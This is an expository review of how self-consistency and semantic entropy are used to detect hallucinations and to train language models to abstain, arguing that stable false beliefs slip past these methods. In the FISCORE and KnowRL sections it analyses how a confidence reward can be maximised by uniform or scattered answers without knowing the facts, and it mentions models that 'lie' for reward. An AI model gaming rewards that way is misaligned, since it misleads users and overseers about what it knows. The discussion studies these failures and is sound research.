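# Stable False Beliefs and the Limits of Self-Consistency in Honesty Training

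## How agreement across samples came to stand for knowledge

Large language models often state false things fluently and confidently. One way to find these errors, or to train a model not to make them, is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. The model's self-consistency on that question is how closely its answers agree in meaning. Researchers who use this method take high self-consistency as a sign that the model knows the answer, and low self-consistency as a sign that it is guessing.

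The inference from agreement to knowledge fails on some questions. For example, the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, though many people think it is. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a paper on repairing truthfulness benchmarks, uses this as a stock misconception, alongside the beliefs that ostriches bury their heads and that carrots sharpen night vision. Suppose a user asks a model ten times whether the Wall is visible from the Moon and gets ten versions of "yes". All ten answers are false, but because they agree perfectly, a measure of agreement would credit the model with knowing this as well as it knows the capital of France.

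A language model can give different answers to the same question because its text is produced by sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, so a new random seed can produce a new answer. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The model gives each token a raw score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If the top token scores one point above its rival, the odds in its favour are about 2.7 to 1 at T = 1, 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 22,000 to 1 at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the software always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Almost any model looks self-consistent at a low enough temperature, so an agreement rate means little unless the temperature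 is reported with it.

### Right, calibrated, honest, self-consistent

Four properties are easy to confuse here. An answer is correct if it matches the facts. Checking this requires a correctness label from a source outside the model.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, measured over a set of answers rather than a single one. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) define it for sampled answers by grouping the samples for each question by meaning and taking the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, then, for example, its most common answer is right on 70 percent of the questions where that share is 70 percent.

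Honesty is saying what one believes, so a parent who sincerely tells a child that astronauts could see the Great Wall of China from the Moon is honest but wrong. People dispute whether language models have beliefs, but the distinction between honesty and accuracy matters for any system whose output can differ from what it internally represents as true. Self-consistency only compares a model's answers with one another, so a model that had learned to repeat a falsehood on purpose would also be self-consistent.

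Even a perfectly calibrated model can consistently repeat a false claim, such as the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space. Suppose a calibrated model gives its most common answer 95 percent of the time on each of a set of questions. By definition, that answer is wrong on one question in twenty. On each of those questions, the probability that ten samples all repeat the wrong answer is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. Calibration limits how often this happens across many questions, but it doesn't help identify which questions are affected.

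Crossing right and wrong with stable and unstable gives four cases.

| | Samples agree in meaning | Samples differ in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | A recalled fact: "Paris", ten times out of ten | A shaky success: the graded answer is right, other samples contradict it |
| **Wrong** | A self-consistent error: the Wall is visible, ten times out of ten | An inconsistent error: a new invention at each attempt |

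When samples differ, a grader still needs one answer to judge. Researchers usually take an extra answer at zero or very low temperature and treat it as the model's own. In the other samples, chance can decide which answer appears. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. With the same instructions, the same model sometimes correctly names the drug's target as KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names it as KRAS G12D.

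Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined the bottom row of the table precisely. They grade the greedy answer and draw fifteen more samples at a temperature of 0.5. An error is self-consistent if all fifteen samples match the wrong greedy answer in meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. The test is strict, since a single differing sample makes the error inconsistent. They found existing detectors much weaker on self-consistent errors. In looser use, the term also covers a wrong answer that returns in nearly every sample, which is closer to what people mean by a settled answer.

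### Why guesses scatter and recalled facts repeat

The case for agreement begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many mentions of the player will put most of its probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", nothing in the training text favours one profession, so the probabilities are nearly equal and repeated samples give different answers.

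Ten identical answers are very unlikely to be blind guesses. If a model has no information and spreads its answers evenly over four options, the chance that ten samples all agree is four to the minus ninth power, or roughly one in 262,000. For a yes-or-no question, it is one in 512. Something in the model must therefore favour the repeated answer, but the calculation does not show what. It could be a well-learned fact, a well-learned myth, or a quirk of training that tilts the model towards one option.

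Nakkiran and colleagues offer a deeper reason to expect agreement to follow accuracy, at least in base models, which have had no training beyond pre-training. Suppose that on some class of questions, 70 percent of a model's samples share one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60 percent of the time. The model's predictions would improve with a simple correction that lowers the probability of the most common answer whenever confidence is 70 percent. Pre-training rewards every such improvement, so a well-trained model should already have made it. The model can make this correction only if it can estimate, before it starts to write, how likely it is to end up with each meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the link between calibration and the absence of easy corrections, and support the remaining steps with partial proofs and a plausibility argument.

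Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters with four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Calibration broke down after reinforcement learning, which developers use to turn a base model into an assistant and which optimizes for a goal other than prediction. It also broke down with chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the model cannot predict at the outset what answer its reasoning will reach. Most people use tuned assistants, many of which reason before they answer, so the relation between agreement and accuracy holds best for models that few people use.

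The argument itself also has a limit. Pre-training rewards predicting text, so when the text mostly gets a question wrong, a model that predicts the text better will give the wrong answer more often. The theory implies calibration on average over questions whose answers resemble the training text, and a model can be calibrated on average while being miscalibrated on a cluster of popular myths.

### Voting over reasoning paths

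The practical use of agreement started with arithmetic. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, popularized the term "self-consistency" as the name of a procedure. This report calls the procedure self-consistency decoding to distinguish it from the property. The model receives a problem with a few worked examples and writes out its reasoning. The software samples many chains of reasoning instead of generating one greedy answer, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common answer.

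In one of their examples, a 60-mile bicycle trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, by different methods. Wang and colleagues suppose that this is typical. A problem can be solved correctly in several ways that all give the same answer, while faulty chains tend to give different wrong answers.

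With 40 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.7, the vote raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, it raised accuracy from 35.8 to 48.3 percent. Small models gained less. For example, UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1 to 7.3 percent on GSM8K. Five or ten samples gave most of the benefit.

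Two side results mattered more for honesty research than the accuracy gains. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model had assigned to the whole chain, adjusted for length, and got 74.1 percent, no better than a plain count. The model had assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions, so weighting by those probabilities added little information to the count. They also found that accuracy on GSM8K was highly correlated with the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer. They concluded that low agreement can serve as a warning and so gives a model some ability to "know when it doesn't know", an idea that later work builds on.

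That finding is compatible with the later result that chain-of-thought breaks calibration. Agreement can roughly rank answers from least to most reliable even when 80 percent agreement does not mean 80 percent accuracy, and the ranking is enough for a warning signal.

The vote cannot correct an error that most samples share. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the vote more certain to select it. Wang and colleagues also observed that a chain of reasoning can reach the right answer through false steps. In one of their examples, the model correctly denied that Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States, but cited population figures that were not exactly correct. The procedure also needs final answers that software can match, such as a number or a multiple-choice option, which rules out most of what people ask a chatbot.

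### Checking a passage against its own retellings

Manakul and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary prose. Their method, SelfCheckGPT, only requires prompting the model repeatedly, without a reference database or access to the model's internal probabilities. The model writes a passage, then writes twenty more in reply to the same prompt at a temperature of 1. The method compares each sentence of the original with the twenty new passages and scores it from 0 (well supported) to 1 (probably invented).

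They tried five ways to make the comparison: a measure of textual similarity, automatically generated quiz questions, word frequencies, a contradiction classifier, and a plain query to a language model. The query worked best. It asked the model whether each retelling supported a given sentence. They scored "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, then averaged each sentence's scores over the twenty retellings.

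Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, most of them about individual people. Annotators graded all 1,908 sentences by hand and found 27 percent accurate. The detectors were scored on how well they identified false sentences, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scoring would get 72.96, the percentage of false sentences in the set. The best version of SelfCheckGPT reached 93.42, while the best score from GPT-3's own token probabilities was 87.51.

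They also replaced the retellings with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. Checking against this source scored 93.59 at flagging false sentences, almost the same as checking for agreement among the retellings. The source helped more on finer tasks. In passages that were not total fabrications, it picked out the badly wrong sentences with a score of 65.26, against 53.19 for the retellings, and it ranked whole passages more nearly as human graders did.

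The choice of material probably explains much of this. GPT-3 was making up birthplaces, careers and prizes for people who rarely appeared in its training data, so there was usually no popular false answer for its samples to agree on. A test built from biographies therefore measures how well a method detects invention. It contains few questions like the one about the Great Wall, so a high score doesn't show how well the method would work on them.

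### Semantic entropy, step by step

SelfCheckGPT scores sentences by averaging pairwise checks. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which appeared at almost the same time, introduced a more principled measure based on entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Entropy computed directly on a model's outputs can overstate the model's uncertainty, because one meaning has many wordings. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If it instead answers "Paris" with 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the total probability of Paris is now 0.9. Merging the two wordings before computing entropy lowers it to 0.33.

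The resulting measure, semantic entropy, is the spread of sampled answers across groups of answers that mean the same thing. The calculation Farquhar and colleagues settled on in 2024 has four steps.

1. Sample a number of answers to the question, ten in their main experiments, at a temperature that lets them differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Compare each new answer with the first member of every existing group. If each of the two entails the other, given the question, the answer joins that group. If it matches none, it starts a group of its own.
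3. Give each group C a probability p(C). This is the sum of the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the group, corrected for length and rescaled so that all groups add up to one. Where a company does not disclose probabilities, use the fraction of samples that fall in the group.
4. Compute SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C), summing over the groups.

The second step, which matters most, requires entailment in both directions, because "on 1 October 1998" implies "in 1998" but not the reverse. A second language model judges whether the entailment holds. Kuhn and colleagues used a small classifier and checked it by hand on 300 generated answers. It was right 92.7 percent of the time on trivia questions and 95.5 percent on reading comprehension.

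Mistakes in grouping distort the score in both directions. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it gave the full date in some samples and only the year in others. The grouping step treated these as different answers, so a correct answer looked made up. The opposite mistake appears in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a companion blog post from OATML, the Oxford group where the method originated. The system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system" as answers to what encephalitis inflames, though only "brain" is correct.

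Three invented runs of ten samples illustrate the formula, with p(C) as the fraction of samples in each group. Results are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Group shares | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris, ten times (right) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon? | Yes, ten times (wrong) | 1.0 | 0 |
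| What does the protein STARD10 do? | Four different functions, given 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 |

For the protein, the sum is 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 1.28. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30. For Paris and for the Wall, the sum is 0, because all the answers fall in a single group with probability 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

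The formula uses only the sizes of the groups. If all ten answers about the Wall changed from a false "yes" to a true "no", the score would still be zero. So no threshold can separate the first two rows of the table, and the same is true for any score that depends only on how the samples divide.

A score of zero from ten samples is also weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared the counting version of the score with a reference value from a hundred samples. They found that with few samples the score is too low on average, because rare meanings have not yet turned up. For example, an answer that a model gives only 74 percent of the time will still come up ten times out of ten in about one run in twenty. McCabe and colleagues borrow a correction from ecology, where biologists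 estimate the number of unseen species from the number seen exactly once. In its basic form, the correction has no effect on a unanimous sample, because no meaning in it occurs exactly once.

The first study tested OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and found that its samples agreed more when its answers were right. On the trivia set, ten samples contained an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. A temperature of 0.5 worked best there, because lower settings hid the model's uncertainty and higher ones made the answers worse.

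### The 2024 results

The 2024 article, published in *Nature*, tested the revised method much more widely. Farquhar and colleagues used five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real queries to Google Search, and elementary mathematics problems. They ran six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on all five sets, using 400 test questions from each. They withheld the background passages that accompany some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question they sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 to compute the entropy and one at 0.1 as the model's best answer, which GPT-4 graded against the reference answer.

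Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten samples over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on its answer, after seeing its other samples and some graded examples | 0.698 |
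| Naive entropy | Spread of samples over wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state, with correctness labels | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy kept its lead across model families and sizes, scoring between 0.78 and 0.81. Counting the answers in each group worked about as well as using the model's probabilities. Accuracy also rose when the system declined to answer the questions with the highest entropy.

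In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The researchers broke the text into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim could answer, then measured how much GPT-4's new answers varied. Semantic entropy again outperformed the simpler checks overall, but a version of P(True) did slightly better once the system discarded more than a fifth of the claims.

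An AUROC of 0.790 means that the score misranks about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Stable errors must account for some of this, because a unanimous wrong answer gets the lowest possible score. It ties with a unanimous right answer, which counts as half a success, and is misranked against any other right answer. As a made-up example, suppose that 30 percent of a model's wrong answers and 80 percent of its right ones are unanimous. The AUROC then cannot exceed 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.82, even if the score ranks all other errors perfectly. For unanimous errors alone, the ceiling is 0.5, the level of a coin toss.

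### What the authors left out, and why

Farquhar and colleagues aimed the method at what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. They did not present it as a general lie detector or fact-checker. They write that it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", and they exclude three other sources of error: training on erroneous data, such as common misconceptions, which makes a model consistently wrong; a model that "lies" in pursuit of a reward; and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation.

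Farquhar and his colleagues consider it unhelpful to call all fluent false statements "hallucinations", because different mechanisms produce them, even though they look alike to a reader. A confabulating model lacks the relevant knowledge, and the remedy is to decline, warn the user or look the answer up. A model that has absorbed a myth does not show that lack, so a test for it will find nothing. According to OATML, the method lets a user be moderately confident of having ruled out a careless error, but it takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer. When the article came out, the University of Oxford (2024) quoted Farquhar on this limit: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

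The division by cause is sound, but the experiments could not apply it. The question sets label answers as right or wrong, but not as confabulated, so the published figures measure how well entropy predicts errors of every kind. The authors acknowledge this and call the results a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a principal category of error in practice, because entropy outperformed embedding regression, which they argue can in principle detect stable errors too.

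That inference is weaker than the rest. The regression was a simple classifier with few training examples, and it may have done worse because it had too little data rather than because there were too few stable errors to find. The open models also date from 2023, and their successors may have a different balance of invented and settled mistakes.

Despite its stated scope, semantic entropy came to be used in training as well as detection. Wang and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that agreement could help select better data for fine-tuning. In 2024 Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, from the same Oxford group, trained a model to decline questions on which its semantic entropy was high and give its usual answer to the rest, without checking whether that answer was true (*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*).

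## How abstention training treats a stable false answer

Abstention training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to say it does not know on some questions and to answer the rest. Researchers first run the model on a set of training questions and sort them into those it seems to know and those it does not. They then write a target text for each question and fine-tune the model to make that text more probable. The sorting can be wrong even when the target is right, and vice versa. For example, one method classifies a question as known when the model consistently gives the same false answer, but still trains the model on the true answer.

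Four questions show how the recipes differ, one for each combination of right or wrong and stable or unstable answers. Suppose a model always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but is right only about half the time when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Suppose it also always says, falsely, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and invents a different function each time it is asked what the protein STARD10 does.

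### R-Tuning: the answer key sorts the questions

Ordinary instruction tuning trains a model to answer every question, including questions about facts it never learned, which teaches it to guess. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy that relies on correctness labels. The model answers each training question once, and the software compares its answer with the dataset's reference answer. Questions whose answers match go into the "certain" set, and the rest go into the "uncertain" set. The target text in both sets contains the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" in the certain set and "I am unsure" in the uncertain set.

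For the question about the Wall, the model answers yes, but the answer key is no. R-Tuning therefore sets the training target to "No" followed by "I am unsure", so the false answer never enters the training text. The target for the Paris question includes "I am sure", and the target for the STARD10 question gives STARD10's real function with "I am unsure". The sotorasib question could receive either label, because R-Tuning uses only one of the model's answers and the model is right about half the time.

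In a variant, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference answer with a stock phrase such as "The answer is unknown" whenever the model had answered incorrectly. They tested it on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of. After this training, LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answered 44 percent of the test questions from familiar subject areas and got 86 percent of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same model answered every question and got 64 percent right. On unfamiliar subject areas, the abstention-trained model answered only 28 percent of the questions and got 70 percent of those right.

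They also checked whether answers vary more on failed questions. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question five times and computed the entropy of its answers. The average entropy was 0.475 on the ParaRel questions that LLaMA-7B had answered correctly and 0.694 on those it had answered incorrectly. Entropy was higher on the failed questions in 13 of 15 comparisons across datasets and models. This supports using entropy in place of an answer key, but only on average. The mean can be higher among the failed questions even if many of them have zero entropy, and the entropy came from a different model than the one that had failed.

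### R-Tuning-U: entropy sorts, but the key still writes the answer

The same paper introduced an unsupervised version, R-Tuning-U, which samples ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and computes the entropy over the distinct answer strings. It then labels the 50 percent of questions with the highest entropy "I am unsure" and the rest "I am sure", however high or low the entropy is overall.

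In the batch of four, sotorasib and STARD10 have the highest entropy and form the unsure half, while Paris and the Wall form the sure half. The sorting therefore treats the model's stable false answer about the Wall as knowledge. In the original recipe, the target still contains the reference answer, so the model trains on "No" followed by "I am sure", which corrects the answer to this one question. Myths outside the training set get no such correction. If the model has learned to write "I am sure" wherever its answers agree, it will write it after those myths too.

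A fixed quota can also force unanimous answers to be marked unsure. If a model answers 70 percent of the training questions unanimously, at least 20 percent of all the questions must be marked unsure despite having unanimous answers. The ranking can't be used to select them, because all unanimous answers score zero.

R-Tuning-U, which sorts by entropy, scored higher than the label-sorted original in 8 of 12 comparisons on ParaRel and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Zhang and colleagues scored both versions by average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are mostly right. With LLaMA-13B, R-Tuning-U scored 80.87 against the original's 77.30 on unfamiliar ParaRel subjects, but 72.66 against 77.41 on unfamiliar MMLU subjects. Both versions were trained on the reference answers, so the comparison shows that entropy is a workable way to decide which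 answers to mark "unsure", but not that a model can learn honesty from its own answers alone.

### Semantic entropy: the model's own answer becomes the target

String entropy counts rewordings as different answers, so it works poorly when answers are a sentence or longer. Tjandra and colleagues replaced it with semantic entropy and removed the reference answers from the training text. Their method has five steps.

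1. Ask the model each training question once at a temperature of 0.1. They call the result its standard response.
2. Ask the same question ten more times at a temperature of 1.0, group the answers by meaning and compute the semantic entropy.
3. Compare the entropy with a threshold τ. Questions above τ go into a high-entropy set, and questions at or below it into a low-entropy set.
4. Use "I don't know the answer" as the target throughout the high-entropy set, and the model's standard response as the target throughout the low-entropy set.
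5. Fine-tune the model on both sets together.

The table takes the four questions through these steps with τ at 0.75. The sample counts are invented.

| Case | Question | Standard response | Ten samples, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, stable | What is the capital of France? | Paris | 10 | 0 | "Paris" |
| Right, unstable | What does sotorasib target? | KRAS G12C | 5, 4, 1 | 0.94 | "I don't know the answer" |
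| Wrong, stable | Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon? | Yes | 10 | 0 | "Yes" |
| Wrong, unstable | What does STARD10 do? | An invented function | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | "I don't know the answer" |

The recipe works as intended on the questions about Paris and STARD10. Declining the sotorasib question gives up a right answer, though a cautious user might accept that from a model that is right only half the time. The question about the Wall is in the low-entropy set, so the model is trained on its own false answer.

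No choice of threshold avoids this. Tjandra and colleagues tried nine values of τ, evenly spaced from 0.25 to 2.25. With ten samples, one differing answer gives an entropy of 0.33, so at the lowest setting the model declines every question without a unanimous answer. At the highest setting it declines only questions with ten different answers, because a single matching pair lowers the entropy to 2.16. A unanimous answer has an entropy of 0, so it stays in the low-entropy set at every setting. Lowering the threshold removes inconsistent answers, both right and wrong, until only unanimous ones remain.

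Fine-tuning probably does little to the answer about the Wall directly. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target text, so a model that already says "yes" with a probability of 0.98 has a loss of only 0.02 on that word. Training has a larger effect on an error that is almost stable. If eight of ten samples give the same false answer and two give another, the entropy is 0.50, which is below a threshold of 0.75, so the more common false answer becomes the training target. Its loss at a probability of 0.8 is 0.22, and training lowers that loss by making the answer more likely. The recipe can therefore turn a mostly consistent error into a fully consistent one. How far this went in practice is unclear, since the fine-tuned models did not fit their training sets exactly.

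### The reported gains

Tjandra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, and on a mixture of three of them. They objected to judging abstention only by accuracy on the answered questions, since a model could score well after answering just ten questions out of 2,500. They proposed the accuracy-engagement distance instead. If a model answers I questions wrongly and C correctly out of N, the distance is √[(I² + (N − C)²) / 2N²]. It ranges from 0, when the model answers every question correctly, to 1, when it answers every question wrongly. A model that answers everything with 70 percent accuracy scores 0.30, while one that answers ten questions out of 2,500 with the same accuracy scores 0.71.

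The averages below use the better of their two semantic-entropy versions, in which Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged whether answers meant the same. Lower is better.

| Test | Semantic entropy | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence answers, same dataset as training | 0.364 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
| Short answers, same dataset as training | 0.428 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
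| Sentence answers, new dataset | 0.406 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |
| Short answers, new dataset | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |

They report reductions in hallucination of up to 30.1 percent for sentence answers and 8.7 percent for short ones. The first figure is how much lower the distance is for semantic entropy than for R-Tuning-U in the top row, and the second is the same comparison with R-Tuning in the row below. Measured against the original model, the improvement is between 4 and 10 percent. R-Tuning-U was also a weak baseline for sentence answers, where nearly every sample is worded differently. Both baselines also differed from the original versions by Zhang and colleagues, which used reference answers as targets instead of the model's own responses.

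The distance measure also responds weakly to stable errors. If a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, 30 wrong with unstable answers and 20 wrong with stable ones, its distance is 0.50. Training it to decline only the 30 questions with unstable errors lowers the distance to 0.38. Declining the 20 with stable errors as well would lower it only to 0.35. A model can therefore score well on this measure without making any progress on stable errors.

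### The case against labels

Tjandra's group said they avoided correctness labels because labels are expensive and, since they come from outside the model, may be noisy and therefore a poor training signal. For the second point they cite Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), who trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. Some probes learned to predict semantic entropy and others whether the answer was correct. The entropy probes generalized better to new tasks. Kossen and colleagues suggest that this is because entropy is a property of the model itself and should be easy to read from its activations, while truth depends on "potentially noisy external information".

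The better transfer is a real advantage, but it would also appear if every label were correct, because the truth about the world may be harder to read from a model's activations than the model's own uncertainty. Random mistakes in an answer key affect scattered questions and partly cancel out over a large dataset. Entropy mislabels every false answer that all of the model's samples agree on, and more data does not correct this error.

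The experiments did use some labels. Tjandra and colleagues chose the threshold τ by comparing nine fine-tuned models and finding the one with the lowest distance on held-out questions. Calculating that distance requires knowing which answers are right and which are wrong. A developer with no answer key could build the training data the same way, but would have to choose τ differently.

A stronger objection to labels is that they make models refuse too much. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that after label-based tuning, a model's accuracy fell from 45.05 to 28.57 percent on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 24.65 to 15.93 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They trace part of the loss to pairs of questions that the model represents almost identically but that have opposite training targets,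 an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other. The model cannot learn to separate them, so it declines both. A stable error is a likely source of such conflicts, because the model repeats it as consistently as a fact it knows.

Zhu and colleagues' solution uses both correctness and certainty. The model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 1.0. Correctness is the share of right answers, and certainty is the average similarity between answers. They keep the most certain of the questions the model answers well and the least certain of those it answers badly, changing the target for the latter to "I don't know". They also discard failed questions on which the model improves during a trial round of fine-tuning, because "I don't know" would then be out of date. On MMLU, the model improved in this way on 69 percent of the questions with low initial correctness.

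The model answers the question about the Wall incorrectly but with the highest possible certainty, so this scheme puts the question at the bottom of the list of candidates for "I don't know". Unless the quota is large enough to reach it, the question drops out of training. Training then neither reinforces the myth nor teaches the model to doubt it, even though the developers had a label showing that it was false.

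*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows what can happen when such questions are left out. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state a percentage of confidence after each answer. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the target confidence for each question depended on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. Cacioli calls this count self-consistency, but it measures accuracy, since it requires an answer key. The model was right all ten times on 48.2 percent of the questions and wrong all ten times on 36.5 percent, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer.

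The planned version trained only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the confidence targets were 95 percent and the model learned to claim high confidence everywhere. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.509, slightly worse than the 0.554 before training. Cacioli then put back the 893 questions where the most common answer was wrong, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. In this version, a model that always says the Wall is visible would train on "yes" with a confidence target of 5 percent. The second run was not part of the registered plan, and accuracy fell by 7.5 points, so the gain still needs replication. Setting the low targets also required labels showing which answers were correct, because targets based on agreement alone would have been 95 percent for any unanimous answer, including a false one.

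### FISCORE: a reward for matching confidence to agreement

The recipes so far prepare fixed targets before training starts. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers during training and a reward makes some of them more likely. In the paper's method, FISCORE, the model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 1.0 and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure." The software groups the answers by meaning and treats the size of each group as the model's real confidence in the answers it contains, with a threshold of five.

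| | Answer in a group of five or more | Answer in a group of four or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes "sure" | 1 | 0 |
| Model writes "unsure" | 0 | 1 |

"Unsure" counts as abstaining. The model is rewarded for accurately stating how common its answer is, whereas a majority-vote reward is for giving the most common answer. For STARD10, where the answers fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the model gets the reward every time it writes "unsure". For the Wall, it gets the reward for writing "sure" and nothing for expressing doubt.

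A model can get the full confidence reward on every question without having learned any of the answers. It can give the same answer in all ten samples and write "sure" each time. The samples then form one group of ten, and each gets a reward of 1 even if the answer is false. The model can also give a different answer in each sample and write "unsure" each time. Each group then has only one member, and each sample again gets a reward of 1.

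An and Xu added a second reward for matching the reference answer, to stop the model from settling on "a uniform but incorrect answer". When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without this reward, the model instead abstained on almost every question. They explain that it was being rewarded for wrong answers given with low confidence.

The choice of training questions may explain why training scattered the model's answers. Before training, An and Xu removed every question with a semantic entropy below 1, partly because such questions led the model to abstain too rarely. If they computed that entropy from ten samples, no answer to a remaining question could have appeared more than six times. Most of the remaining groups of matching answers were probably small, which would have made "unsure" the easier response to learn. If the sampled answers to most questions had been unanimous, the same reward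 might have pushed the model towards uniform answers.

*KnowRL* (2025), another method that rewards agreement, ran into a similar problem. The model writes its own practice tasks, judges repeatedly whether it can do each one, and earns reward when those judgements agree. *KnowRL* reports that models drifted towards tasks that were far too easy or far too hard, on which their judgements readily agree. The remedy was to filter out repetitive tasks, tasks with telltale keywords such as "video", and garbled text.

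FISCORE's accuracy reward cannot correct an error that all ten samples share, even though it has a weight of 4, against 1 for the confidence reward and 2 for correct formatting. The training algorithm compares each sample with the others in its group of ten by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all ten samples contain the claim that the Wall is visible, eight with "sure" and two with "unsure". None earns the accuracy reward, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The "sure" samples get a total reward of 3 and the "unsure" samples get 2, so training makes "sure" more likely.

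One right answer among ten samples changes the outcome. If nine samples are "yes" and "sure" while the tenth is "no" and "unsure", the nine score 3 each and the tenth scores 7. After the adjustment, the tenth has an advantage of 3 and the others have about −0.33, so training pushes the model strongly towards the right answer. The accuracy reward therefore works on false answers when the model occasionally gives the right one instead.

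In the published experiments, the entropy filter removed fully unanimous errors before this stage. Of the four example questions, only the one about STARD10 would have remained. This tuning does not directly encourage a model to keep saying that the Wall is visible, but the model learns from other questions to attach "sure" to answers on which its samples agree.

FISCORE did better overall than the methods it was compared with. An and Xu trained on 15,000 ParaRel questions and measured reliability by combining two scores, one for still answering questions the original model had got right and one for abstaining on those it had got wrong. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ParaRel, FISCORE scored 74.3, behind R-Tuning at 79.0 and semantic-entropy fine-tuning at 76.6. On TriviaQA, which was not used in training, FISCORE scored 70.8, while the other two fell to 49.5 and 47.7. Much of the difference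 came from answering more questions; on the new datasets, FISCORE declined fewer than semantic-entropy fine-tuning did and also gave more wrong answers.

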